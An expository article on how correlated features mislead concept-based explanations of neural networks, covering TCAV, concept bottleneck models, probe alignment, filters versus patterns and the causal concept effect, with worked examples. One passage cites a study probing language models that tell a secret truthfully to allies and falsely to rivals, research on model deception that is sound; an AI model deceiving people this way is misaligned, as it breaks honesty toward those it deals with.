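# Correcting concept-based explanations for confounding with causal methods

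## Concept-based explanations and how correlated features mislead them

A concept-based explanation describes a machine-learning model's behaviour in terms of properties that people have words for, such as whether a photograph shows a car, whether a knee X-ray shows a bone spur, or whether a sentence is true. Researchers want such explanations because a neural network takes in pixels or word fragments and processes them as long lists of numbers, neither of which means much to a reader. But the properties of real inputs are often correlated. Cars tend to appear with roads and traffic lights, so a method that searches for "car" can detect the road instead and still label the result "car". Since about 2019, researchers have tried to separate concepts from such correlates using tools from causal inference, which Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe as the science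 of understanding the consequences of interventions.

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder et al., 2019) illustrates the problem with a network that recognises bicycles. Cars and bicycles often appear together in its training photographs (correlation 0.8), but the photographs are varied enough, and the network powerful enough, that it has learned to recognise bicycles without relying on cars. Editing the cars out of a bicycle photograph leaves the output virtually unchanged. An explanation that lists "car" among the reasons for the network's bicycle decisions is therefore wrong, but many interpretability methods can produce it.

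### How a concept becomes a direction or a unit

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a vector of numbers called activations. We write a(x) for the activations of photograph x at a chosen layer. A probe is a simple classifier, trained after the network, that predicts a concept such as "car" from a(x). Training a probe requires labelled examples, so probing finds only the concepts that somebody was already looking for, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Most probes are linear, which means they compute a weighted sum of the activations and predict "car" when the sum passes a threshold.

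The weights of a linear probe define a direction in activation space, which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) calls a concept activation vector, or CAV. To get a CAV for "car", an analyst collects photographs with cars and a set of random photographs, trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on the two sets, and takes the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. In one of the paper's tests, 30 pictures per concept were enough. "Car" does not need to be one of the labels the network was trained on.

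Testing with CAVs, or TCAV, then uses the direction to ask about a class. Let s(a) be the network's bicycle score as a function of the activations, and v a CAV of length one. The sensitivity of photograph x to the concept is the slope of the score along v:

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [ s(a(x) + εv) − s(a(x)) ] / ε = ∇s(a(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs for which that slope is positive:

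TCAV = (number of bicycle photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of bicycle photographs)

The TCAV score counts only the sign of S(x), so a concept that slightly raises the class score in every photograph gets 1.0, the same as one that dominates it. Even a random set of pictures yields some direction, so Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, against fresh random photographs and discard concepts whose TCAV scores do not differ significantly from 0.5. This test filters out chance results but does not protect against a correlated feature, because the road is behind the cars in all 500 runs.

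A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has concepts built in from the start. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) give one layer of the network one unit per concept and train those units to match human annotations. The model first computes concept values ĉ = g(x) from the image, then a label r(ĉ) from those values alone. For example, a bicycle model might estimate "handlebars", "spokes" and "car" and compute its label from those three numbers. Users can overwrite a concept value and see how the label changes, which more recent descriptions, such as *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), still present as the main advantage of CBMs. On bird photographs, the concept units got about 3% of concept values wrong, compared with about 9% for linear probes that Koh and colleagues trained on an ordinary network.

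### Seeing a car and putting one there

City streets have more cars than country lanes, and more bicycles too. The type of scene is a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate although neither causes the other. A causal graph records such assumptions as arrows from causes to effects. Here the arrows run from scene to car and to bicycle, from all of these to the image, and from the image to the network's output. A structural causal model adds an equation for every variable, with a noise term u for whatever the graph leaves out:

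```
scene   = u1
car     = h1(scene, u2)
bicycle = h2(scene, u3)
image   = g(scene, car, bicycle, u4)
output  = f(image)
```

Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, writes do(car = 1) for an intervention that sets the variable from outside. The intervention replaces the equation for car with car = 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. This differs from picking out the photographs that already contain cars, which also tends to select city streets and therefore bicycles. The intervention puts a car into every photograph, including those of country lanes, without adding or removing bicycles.

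An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a network gives each of a thousand photographs a bicycle score of 0.9 if it contains a bicycle and 0.1 if it doesn't, regardless of whether it contains cars.

| Photographs with | Number | Bicycle score f |
|---|---|---|
| car and bicycle | 450 | 0.9 |
| car, no bicycle | 50 | 0.1 |
| bicycle, no car | 50 | 0.9 |
| neither | 450 | 0.1 |

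The correlation between cars and bicycles in this table is 0.8, as in the case of Goyal and colleagues. Comparing photographs as they come gives:

E[f | car = 1] = (450 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.1) / 500 = 0.82

E[f | car = 0] = (50 × 0.9 + 450 × 0.1) / 500 = 0.18

The difference is 0.64, on a scale where the network's scores span only 0.8. Adding a car to all thousand photographs, or removing the cars from all of them, still leaves a bicycle in half. E[f | do(car = 1)] and E[f | do(car = 0)] therefore both equal 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Their difference, which Goyal and colleagues call the causal concept effect, is zero.

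An analyst could also use this table to remove the confounding by comparing photographs that all have a bicycle, or all lack one. Among the 500 photographs with a bicycle, the score is 0.9 with or without a car. This works because the table lists the only feature that affects the score. Nobody has a complete list of such features for natural photographs, so Goyal and colleagues do not rely on this kind of adjustment.

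More photographs would not separate the causal effect from confounding. In Pearl's simplest case, with standardised variables and y = βx + u_y, the covariance of x and y equals β + Cov(u_x, u_y), which is the causal effect plus the covariance of the background factors. An observed value of 0.64 could be all effect, all confounding or any mixture. Pearl concludes that statistics alone can neither detect nor correct confounding, and that doing so requires causal assumptions that observational data cannot test. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* contains a general theorem that observational data almost always leave questions about interventions underdetermined.

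Neural networks are in one respect easier to study than patients or economies, because the last equation, output = f(image), is fully known and anyone with the model can run it on any image. But g, the process that would put a car in a photograph while keeping everything else the same, is missing. For some concepts such a change may not even make sense; for example, an empty road can't stay empty once a car is added.

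TCAV never runs the intervention, and the bicycle example shows how this can mislead. Suppose the chosen layer holds two numbers, the first tracking bicycles cleanly and the second tracking cars noisily, and the bicycle score depends only on the first. An analyst trains a car probe on the thousand photographs. The presence of a bicycle agrees with the presence of a car in 90% of them, so the probe gains accuracy by putting some weight on the bicycle number, and the CAV might be (0.28, 0.96). A step along the CAV slightly raises the bicycle number, and therefore the bicycle score, in every photograph. The TCAV score for "car" is therefore 1.0, even though adding a real car would change only the second number and leave the bicycle score unchanged.

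Trained networks can show a similar effect. Goyal and colleagues built a data set of coloured bars in which 60% of horizontal bars and 40% of vertical ones were red, and the network had to tell horizontal from vertical. Recolouring the bars had an average effect of 0.00 on its output. The unadjusted difference in output between red and green bars was 0.21, and the TCAV score for colour was 0.76.

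### What an explanation has to establish

Concept-based methods produce explanations such as "the network uses cars to recognise bicycles", and readers tend to infer more from them than any one method can support. This explanation rests on the assumption that the direction, unit or annotation labelled "car" measures cars. Its main claim is that the network's output depends on cars. A hurried reader may also conclude that cars and bicycles actually occur together on the streets. Each of these can be true while the others are false, and evidence for one is mostly useless for the others.

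Testing whether a probe detects a concept or only its correlates requires images where the two don't appear together, such as cars on lawns or streets with no cars. High accuracy on typical photographs is weak evidence that a probe detects cars, since a probe for roads would also score well on them. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 objects without showing them any examples of the object. These probes still reached an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. Concept bottleneck models have the same problem, even though their units are named after concepts. Koh and colleagues concede in a footnote that a skewed validation set can hide a unit's reliance on spurious correlations, and *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that the concepts in such models did not correspond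 to anything semantically meaningful in the input.

To test whether the output depends on the concept, an analyst has to intervene, by changing the concept in the input or erasing it from the activations, and see whether the output changes. A probe alone can't show this dependence, because the activations may contain information about cars that no later layer uses. For this reason, Sharkey and colleagues would use probes only to generate hypotheses. Kim and colleagues did include an intervention in one check of TCAV. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with the name of the object (sometimes the wrong name) written in the picture, then removed the captions and measured how much accuracy fell. TCAV scores closely tracked the result, which is evidence for the method. However, they built the CAVs from caption examples in which all the other pixels were shuffled, which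 removed the caption's most obvious correlate, the object above it. An analyst who collects street photographs of cars would still have the correlated features in the examples.

In a bottleneck model the intervention is easy, since overwriting a unit shows directly how the label depends on that unit. Whether the unit measures the concept it is named after is a separate question, as results from Koh and colleagues show. On knee X-rays, replacing just two predicted concepts with their true values cut the error in grading arthritis from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. In a version trained with far more weight on the grade than on the concepts, supplying the true values made the grades slightly worse. The output still depended on those units, but they no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

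Experiments on a network cannot establish how a concept and a label are related in the world. That requires data about the world, and the relationship may be only a correlation or may be causal. Koh and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which swelling is highly correlated with arthritis but does not cause it. A bottleneck model can still use swelling to predict arthritis, and correcting its estimate of swelling can improve the predicted grade, but inducing swelling in a healthy patient would not give them arthritis. Annotated cases can show that the two occur together, but showing that one causes the other requires an experiment or a defensible causal graph.

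### Where the correlation gets in

Correlations in the concept annotations can distort an explanation before any model is involved. Suppose annotators mark "car" whenever they see what looks like headlight glare, including the glare of street lamps at dusk. The time of day then affects both the pixels and the recorded concept, and a model trained to predict "car" learns features of dusk. Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, formalise this as c = d + h(u), where c is the recorded annotation, d is the unconfounded concept, which depends on the label, and h(u) is the contribution of a hidden variable u that also influences the image but is independent of the label. To correct for this, they use the class label as an instrument, a source of variation in the concept that u does not affect.

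Bahadori and Heckerman offer evidence of confounding from a standard collection of bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes. They predict each attribute twice, once from the photograph and once from the species alone. For 112 attributes, the photograph predicts the annotation better. Hidden variables would produce that pattern, but so would noise, as they acknowledge, and so would real variation among birds of one species. We therefore cannot tell from the count how many annotations are confounded.

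Cleaning annotations can also add correlations. Koh and colleagues, working with the same birds, found the attribute labels noisy and replaced each one with the majority label for the species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. A photograph that hides the wings is then still labelled "black wings", and a model can predict that label only from the rest of the bird.

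In the bicycle table, the correlation enters at a different point. The labels for "car" are perfect, but the concepts themselves are correlated in the photographs the analyst uses to explain the network. This undermines the inference from "scores are higher where there are cars" to "the output depends on cars". If the analyst runs the same network on 250 photographs of each type, the difference of 0.64 drops to zero.

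Concepts can also be correlated in the network's own training data, and the network may then learn to rely on the correlated concept. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. A standard network misclassified 63% of the test birds, while bottleneck models misclassified 48 to 50%. An explanation of the standard network that named the background would have been correct. But the plain difference in scores is large whether or not a network relies on the correlated concept, so an analyst cannot use it to distinguish the two cases.

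The hardest case arises when two candidate concepts have the same label on every example in a probe's training set. In the bicycle table, 100 of the thousand photographs separate cars from bicycles, and a careful method can use them. But if every car photograph in a training set shows a street and every other photograph shows a kitchen, no example separates "car" from "street", and a probe for one is identical to a probe for the other. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this perfect aliasing and studies it in language models that should tell a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, "the true bit" and "the answer the task prescribes" always have the same label, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be named for either concept. Adding more of them does not help. The training set has to include conversations with rivals,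 where the true bit and the prescribed answer are opposites.

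## Image probes that respond to a concept's surroundings

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used the mistakes of ordinary probes to train new probes without any examples of the target object. They worked with ResNet50, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. For each object, such as "dog" or "building", they first trained an ordinary probe on activations from a late layer, using 50 photographs with the object and 50 without.

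For "horse", they then ran this first probe on more photographs without horses until it had wrongly labelled 50 of them "horse". A second probe learned to tell these 50 from ordinary photographs without horses.

The two probes were similarly accurate and had similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the probes for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that share a room. The procedure guarantees some of the similarity between the two probes, because the first selects the second's training photographs. The two probes also share more than a response to scenery. The false positives for "car" suggested a response to roads and buildings, but those for "dog" suggested a response to features of living animals, which dogs have too.

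### Measuring alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues define a probe's alignment as how well its direction captures the intended concept, and they propose three kinds of metric to measure it. Hard accuracy is the probe's accuracy after they replace the background of each test photograph with a random picture that lacks the object. A probe that depends on pasture to detect horses should fail on a horse pasted onto a beach.

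The segmentation score uses the fact that a linear probe's output is a sum. Each activation in the chosen layer belongs to one cell of a coarse grid laid over the photograph, so the sum splits into one contribution φ per cell. The score is the share of the positive contributions that falls inside the object's outline, averaged over photographs:

S = mean of [ (sum of positive φ inside the outline) / (sum of positive φ everywhere) ]

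Augmentation robustness measures how far the probe's output moves under an edit that leaves the object in place, such as flipping the photograph, removing its colour, adding noise or changing its background. If Δ is the resulting change in activations and v the CAV, of length one, then:

R = 1 − mean of ( |v · Δ| / ‖Δ‖ )

The comparison covered several ways of finding a CAV. The usual way is a classifier probe. Difference-of-means probes subtract the average activations without the object from the average with it. Segmentation probes learn to predict the object's outline, and mixed probes average the classifier and segmentation directions. Pooled versions sum each feature over all grid cells before training.

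| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Classifier, pooled | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Difference of means | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Difference of means, pooled | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.155 | 0.913 |
| Segmentation | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Segmentation, pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |
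| Mixed | 0.831 | 0.571 | 0.193 | 0.957 |
| Mixed, pooled | 0.848 | 0.586 | 0.205 | 0.968 |

The classifier probes' accuracy drops from 83% to 55% with new backgrounds, where guessing gives 50%. Some of that drop may come from the pasted photographs looking unnatural to the network. The segmentation probes lose only four points, but they had much less accuracy to lose. In the other two columns, the differences between probes are more informative than the values themselves. A probe that spread its contributions evenly over the photograph would get a segmentation score equal to the object's share of the area, so 0.16 means little without the object's size. A random direction would also have a robustness close to 1, because in a space with this many dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to almost any Δ.

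### Why pooling and outlines help

An ordinary probe has a separate weight for every feature in every grid cell, far more than 100 training photographs can determine. All 148 classifier probes fitted their training data perfectly, but many other directions would have too, including some that rely on coincidences of position. The probe for "building", for example, responded to an upper corner of the photograph, possibly because it was detecting sky. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) produced this kind of effect on purpose by training probes for "red" on images with the red shapes confined to one side. The largest weights ended up on that side.

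Pooling leaves one weight per feature, so the probe can't treat a feature in the corner differently from the same feature in the middle. This suits a convolutional network like ResNet50, which applies the same feature detectors across the whole photograph and so responds to a car in much the same way wherever it appears. Pooling raised hard accuracy for every type of probe. It also raised every segmentation score except that of the segmentation probes, which fell from 0.231 to 0.225, a drop about as large as the variation between repeated runs. However, pooling doesn't remove the influence of the roads that appear in most photographs of cars, because their features still enter the sum.

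Training a probe on outlines of the car does help separate the car from the road. A segmentation probe must predict whether the car is in each cell, so the road beside the car becomes a negative example from the same photograph. Cars and roads may be highly correlated across photographs, but they mostly occupy different cells. The drawbacks are lower ordinary accuracy and a tendency to respond to textures. The segmentation probe for "car" responded to shiny metal, which is inside the outline of a car but not very specific to cars. The method also requires someone to draw the outlines, and it doesn't apply to concepts without a location, such as "black-and-white photograph".

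None of the probes was fully aligned, but they still had some use. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues ran TCAV with "dog" on all 1,000 classes, a step along the dog direction raised the score of dog breeds about 70% of the time, whichever probe supplied the direction, compared with close to 50% for most other classes. These results come from a single network and from objects with clear outlines, and the TCAV scores depended heavily on the layer.

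### Filters and patterns

Difference-of-means probes have the lowest hard accuracy and segmentation scores in the table. Yet in *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) recommend this estimator as more faithful to the concept than a classifier's weights, and their experiments support them. Both findings can hold because of what each estimator computes.

From here on, let x be the vector of activations (not the photograph) and z the concept, with all variables centred on zero. Σxx contains the covariances of the activations with each other, and Σxz their covariances with the concept. A least-squares probe predicts z from x, and its weights are called the filter:

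filter = Σxx⁻¹ Σxz

The pattern comes from the opposite regression, which predicts each activation from z. If z has variance one:

pattern = Σxz

Pahde and colleagues show that the pattern for a concept that is either present or absent is the difference of means. The distinction between filters and patterns comes from brain imaging, where Haufe and colleagues (2014) worked out how to convert a filter into a pattern. Brain imaging researchers wanted to know which parts of the brain carry a signal, and a decoder's weights can mislead them. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that a decoder often puts weight on sources with no relevant signal because they help cancel correlated noise.

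A layer with two activations is enough to show this. Let x = (z + n, n), where n is noise with variance one, independent of z. Then:

Σxx = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], Σxz = (1, 0)

filter = (1, −1), pattern = (1, 0)

The filter recovers z exactly by subtracting the second activation from the first, so it is the ideal detector. But raising z by one moves the activations by (1, 0), which is the pattern. Suppose a class score equals the second activation. Changing the concept would not affect the score, but the score's slope along the filter is −1, so TCAV would show that the concept always lowers it.

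Now let x = (z, y), where z is "car", y is "bicycle", and the two have variance one and correlation ρ because both are common in city streets. Then:

Σxx = [[1, ρ], [ρ, 1]], Σxz = (1, ρ)

filter = (1, 0), pattern = (1, ρ)

Adding a car without changing the bicycles moves the activations by (1, 0), so in this case the filter gives the correct direction. A class score equal to the bicycle activation has slope ρ along the pattern, so TCAV with the pattern as its concept direction would wrongly attribute the score to cars.

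Suppose instead that y is the car's shadow. The covariances can be the same, with y = ρz plus independent noise, but adding a car now adds its shadow too. The activations move by (1, ρ), so the pattern is right in this case. No estimator that uses only these covariances can distinguish the bicycle from the shadow, because they are the same in both cases.

| Activations | Filter | Pattern | Effect of raising z by 1 |
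|---|---|---|---|
| (z + n, n), n independent noise | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (z, y), y only correlated with z | (1, 0) | (1, ρ) | (1, 0) |
| (z, y), y caused by z | (1, 0) | (1, ρ) | (1, ρ) |
| (z + n, n, y), y only correlated with z | (1, −1, 0) | (1, 0, ρ) | (1, 0, 0) |

The last row combines the noise with the bicycle, and neither estimator finds the right direction. The filter handles the bicycle correctly only when one activation tracks cars perfectly. If the first activation is z plus independent noise of variance σ², the filter becomes proportional to (1 − ρ², ρσ²). With ρ = 0.8 and σ² = 1, that is (0.36, 0.8), so the car probe puts more than twice as much weight on bicycles as on cars. The pattern, (1, 0.8), is closer to the right direction than the filter is.

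Pahde and colleagues tested the estimators on images where they controlled the concept. They stamped dates on photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands and swapped body parts of computer-generated birds, and they took the change in activations between the two versions of an image as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, the pattern was closer to that direction than the weights of a standard linear classifier were, although the classifier was better at detecting the concept. Their proof that the pattern is robust assumes that noise is independent of the concept label. The bird images nearly meet this assumption because each class had one defining part and the other parts were random, but ordinary photographs of cars don't meet it.

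This helps to explain the pattern's poor results in the work of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, although filters have an advantage on hard accuracy anyway because it measures detection. They also found that classifier probes improved with more training photographs, while difference-of-means probes did not. If 99 of 100 car photographs show a road, the one without a road barely changes the average, but a classifier can use that photograph to shift weight away from the road.

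### Entangled concepts

Correlations between concepts also make their CAVs more similar. Nicolson and colleagues call a concept's CAV entangled with a second concept if images with the second concept score higher along the CAV than images without it. They trained networks on three versions of a data set of coloured, textured shapes. Colour and shape were unrelated in the first version, only triangles could be red in the second, and red and triangle always occurred together in the third. The cosine similarity between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" rose with each version, and in the third it approached the similarity between repeated CAVs for a single concept.

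Nicolson and colleagues then ran TCAV on the class "striped triangles", which has nothing to do with colour. When colour was unrelated to shape, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. When only triangles could be red, "red" also had a high score, similar to TCAV's error on coloured bars. They think the network was unlikely to be using red, since it correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set. This is some evidence, but a network could count red as extra evidence for a triangle and still classify every such image correctly. Recolouring the shapes would be a more direct test.

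The choice of images without the concept also affects what a probe detects. In a test on skin cancer, Nicolson and colleagues trained probes for medical concepts such as "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures". With random images as negatives, the probes were only 50–65% accurate. Using images in which experts had marked the structures as absent raised accuracy to 60–75%, but then concepts with opposite meanings often had the most similar CAVs. This was probably because they shared negatives, so both probes could succeed by detecting vascular structures of any kind. The TCAV scores looked medically sensible, with irregular structures counting towards a cancer prediction, but Nicolson and colleagues still concluded that nobody should interpret them.

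Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, try to remove the entanglement by training all the CAVs together. They start from patterns and add a penalty, where the rows of C are the CAVs, I is the identity matrix and α sets the penalty's strength:

loss = pattern loss + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

CCᵀ contains the cosine similarity of every pair of CAVs, so the penalty pushes each pair towards a right angle. On celebrity photographs with 40 annotated attributes, the CAVs became almost perpendicular and on average detected their concepts nearly as well as before, though detection got worse for "young" and better for "pale skin". When an image generator was used to edit faces, adding the original "necktie" CAV also added a moustache or glasses, while the new CAV added mainly the tie.

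Another experiment used a network trained to recognise blond hair from photographs in which a printed timestamp often accompanied blond hair, and a white box often accompanied the timestamp. Removing the original timestamp direction from the activations made the network slightly more accurate on photographs with timestamps, but much less accurate on clean ones. Removing the new direction instead gave good accuracy on both.

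Requiring perpendicular directions still assumes something about how the network represents concepts. In the example with cars and bicycles, the two patterns are (1, ρ) and (ρ, 1), and the nearest pair of perpendicular unit vectors is (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is correct. If y is instead the car's shadow, the same calculation removes a real effect of adding a car. The penalty also separates a concept only from other annotated concepts, which in the timestamp experiment included the white box. If nobody has annotated roads, the CAV for "car" can be perpendicular to every other CAV and still point partly towards roads.

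## Changing one concept in an image: the causal concept effect

Correcting the direction that represents a concept cannot remove a correlate that nobody has annotated. Instead of using directions, Goyal and colleagues change the concept in the image, keep everything else the same, and measure how the network's output changes. Unlike TCAV, this method requires only the network's inputs and outputs, so it also works when the analyst can't see the network's activations.

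### The definition

Their structural causal model has two equations. C0 is the concept under study, such as "car", and C1 to Ck are the other concepts, each either present (1) or absent (0):

```
(C0, C1, ..., Ck) = h(noise_C)
image = g(C0, C1, ..., Ck, noise_I)
```

A single function h produces all the concepts together, which is how cars and bicycles can be correlated. As before, g turns the concepts into an image, and the intervention do(C0 = a) overrides the value of "car" but not that of "bicycle". The causal concept effect, or CaCE, is the resulting difference in the average output of the network f:

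CaCE(C0, f) = E_g[ f(image) | do(C0 = 1) ] − E_g[ f(image) | do(C0 = 0) ]

Statisticians call this quantity an average treatment effect. If f is the probability of a class, CaCE lies between −1 and 1.

The subscript g indicates that the effect depends on how the concept gets into the image. One g is pasting the same cut-out car into the same corner of every photograph. Another is the real-world process that produces ordinary street photographs, and a network may respond differently to the two. An analyst can do the pasting exactly but has to approximate the real-world process.

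The equations also assume that one concept can change while all the others stay fixed, which is impossible for concepts that exclude each other, such as "car" and "empty road". This assumption rules out effects that pass through other concepts, so if "shadow" is one of the concepts, adding a car does not add its shadow.

### Coloured bars

Goyal and colleagues first measured CaCE on their images of red and green bars, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. Because a program had drawn the images, the researchers could intervene exactly on colour. They redrew every test image with the bar in the other colour, kept its position and width, and averaged the change in the network's output.

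When each class had equal numbers of red and green bars, CaCE was zero, and the TCAV score also indicated that colour was unimportant. In a second version, 90% of the horizontal bars were red but only 10% of the vertical ones. With enough training data, the network still made the same prediction for a bar in either colour, so CaCE remained zero, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0.

A TCAV score is a share of images and CaCE is a difference in output, so the gap between these numbers is not an error of 1.0. A concept that raises the output by 0.01 in every image correctly gets 1.0 from TCAV and 0.01 from CaCE. But TCAV also failed to distinguish a network that used colour from one that ignored it. When 99% of horizontal bars and 1% of vertical ones were red, the network relied on colour, with a CaCE of 0.58, but its TCAV score was 1.00, the same as for the network that ignored colour.

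The unadjusted difference in output between red and green bars can't distinguish them either. For a network that classifies all the 90/10 bars correctly and with full confidence, this difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, even if colour has no effect on the output.

CaCE can also miss a dependence, because it is an average. If glasses raise the output by 0.3 for half of the faces and lower it by 0.3 for the other half, CaCE is zero even though the output depends on glasses for every face. Measuring the effect for each face separately would reveal the dependence.

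### Two estimators for images nobody can redraw

For natural photographs, Goyal and colleagues replace the drawing program with a generator learned from data, a conditional variational autoencoder. An encoder network compresses an image into a probability distribution over short codes z, and a decoder network rebuilds the image from one of these codes. Training also keeps the codes close to a fixed distribution, so decoding a random code from that distribution produces a new image. In the conditional version, both networks also receive labels, here the concept C and the class L. Ideally, z contains only what the labels leave out, such as the position of a bar.

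The decoder-only estimator works entirely with generated images:

1. Choose a class L and draw a random code z.
2. Decode z once with C = 1 and once with C = 0, keeping L and z the same.
3. Run the classifier on both images and subtract the second output from the first.
4. Average the differences over many random codes.

The encoder-decoder estimator starts from a real image:

1. Encode the image together with its class and concept labels, and draw a code z from the resulting distribution.
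2. Decode z with the same class but the opposite concept value.
3. Run the classifier on the real image and the generated one, and subtract the output without the concept from the output with it.
4. Average over the images of interest.

The second estimator can explain a single image or a chosen set of images, such as the classifier's mistakes. In one example, a classifier was trained to tell women from men using photographs in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. When the generator removed one woman's glasses, the classifier's probability that she was a woman fell from 0.88 to 0.40, an effect of 0.48. Another classifier, trained on photographs in which 60% of the women and 40% of the men wore glasses, lowered its probability for a different woman only from 0.94 to 0.92.

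### How close the estimates came

Besides the bars, Goyal and colleagues used photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object, such as a dog, pasted into some of them. The objects in this data set, COCO-Miniplaces, come from one photograph collection and the scenes from another. The object always had the same size and position, so adding or removing it gave the true effect. They chose bathrooms and showers because the two are easy to confuse, and the network learned to ignore the object when the classes were easier to tell apart.

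| Images | Concept in first / second class | True CaCE | Decoder only | Encoder-decoder | Unadjusted difference | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bathroom, shower | 60% / 40% | 0.130 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.230 | 0.723 |
| Bathroom, shower | 95% / 5% | 0.604 | 0.543 | 0.262 | 0.791 | 0.988 |
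| Bathroom, shower | 99% / 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 | 1.000 |
| Bathroom, shower | 99% / 50% | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.291 | 0.490 | 0.944 |

The decoder-only estimate is within about 0.06 of the true effect in every row. The encoder-decoder estimate is too low in every row, by about half in the 99/1 cases and by almost the whole effect in the third row. An analyst relying on it in that row would conclude that the network ignores colour, when recolouring a bar changes the output by 0.39 on average.

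Goyal and colleagues don't explain the gap between the two estimators. Rare combinations such as green horizontal bars can't fully account for it, because the decoder-only estimator has to generate those too. The gap may arise because the encoder-decoder estimator compares a real image with a generated one, so general flaws such as blur affect the measured difference. The code of a real red bar may also retain some information about its colour, which would counteract the flipped label.

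Both estimators did well on coloured-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit tends to have its own colour. Goyal and colleagues averaged the absolute changes in the ten class probabilities, so the largest possible effect was 0.2, when one class loses all its probability to another. Across seven levels of bias, the true effects ranged from 0.058 to 0.094, and every estimate was within 0.005 of the true value. The unadjusted differences were much larger, from 0.118 to 0.154. All fourteen estimates were slightly too high, perhaps because absolute changes can't cancel out, so random flaws in the generated images increase the average. Estimates that used an autoencoder with a convolutional encoder to generate the images were 8–49% closer to the truth than those that used a simpler autoencoder.

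### The generator learns from the same confounded data

Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder is vulnerable to confounding and might, for example, generate cars when asked for bicycles. The invented bicycle table from the first section shows how this could distort an estimate. Suppose a generator receives only the label "car" and learns the thousand photographs perfectly. As in the photographs, 90% of its images with cars contain a bicycle, compared with 10% of its images without cars. The average bicycle scores are then 0.82 and 0.18, so the estimated effect is 0.64, the same confounded difference that the method was meant to avoid. Using the same z for both images does not change this result, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages.

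The generator of Goyal and colleagues also receives the class label, which removes this particular error. With L fixed, either both images contain a bicycle or neither does, so their scores are equal and the estimate is correctly zero. More generally, if a decoder reproduces the images for every combination of C and L perfectly, and the analyst draws the classes in proportion to their frequency, the decoder-only estimate is:

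Σ over classes l of P(L = l) × ( E[f | C = 1, L = l] − E[f | C = 0, L = l] )

This is a comparison within each class. An analyst with enough real photographs of every combination of concept and class could compute it without a generator. It removes confounding between the concept and the label, but not between the concept and anything else. If cars appear with roads and the network responds to roads, the estimated effect of the car will include the effect of the road.

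The experiments with known true effects don't test this harder case. In the bar, digit and bathroom images, the researchers correlated the concept only with the class label, which the generator receives as an input. The close agreement in the table therefore shows that the decoder-only estimator can handle a confounder it has a label for.

The CelebA photographs of celebrities' faces contain many other correlations, but the true effect of a concept is unknown there. Goyal and colleagues estimated the effect of blond hair on a classifier of women and men. They edited the photographs with StarGAN, another image generator, to get a reference value. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men in the training data were blond, the reference was 0.523, the decoder-only estimate 0.585, the encoder-decoder estimate 0.513 and the unadjusted difference 0.752. The encoder-decoder estimates were within 0.01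 of the reference at all five levels of bias. But the reference also came from comparing real photographs with generated ones, the procedure that fell far short of the true effect on the images of bars. Both generators also learned from photographs of faces, so they could make the same mistake, such as adding make-up along with blond hair.

### Two diagnostic tests

Goyal and colleagues propose two tests for detecting bad generators without true counterfactual images. The first uses the class label itself as the concept. Changing the digit in an image from 3 to 7 should have a large effect on any accurate digit classifier, so a small effect means that the generator hasn't learned how labels relate to images. In the second, each image gets a random label, and the estimated effect of that label should be zero.

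On the coloured digits, the first test gave 0.152 out of a possible 0.2, and the second gave 0.003. The first value would probably be below 0.2 even with a perfect generator, because the classifier relied partly on colour, which stays the same when the digit changes.

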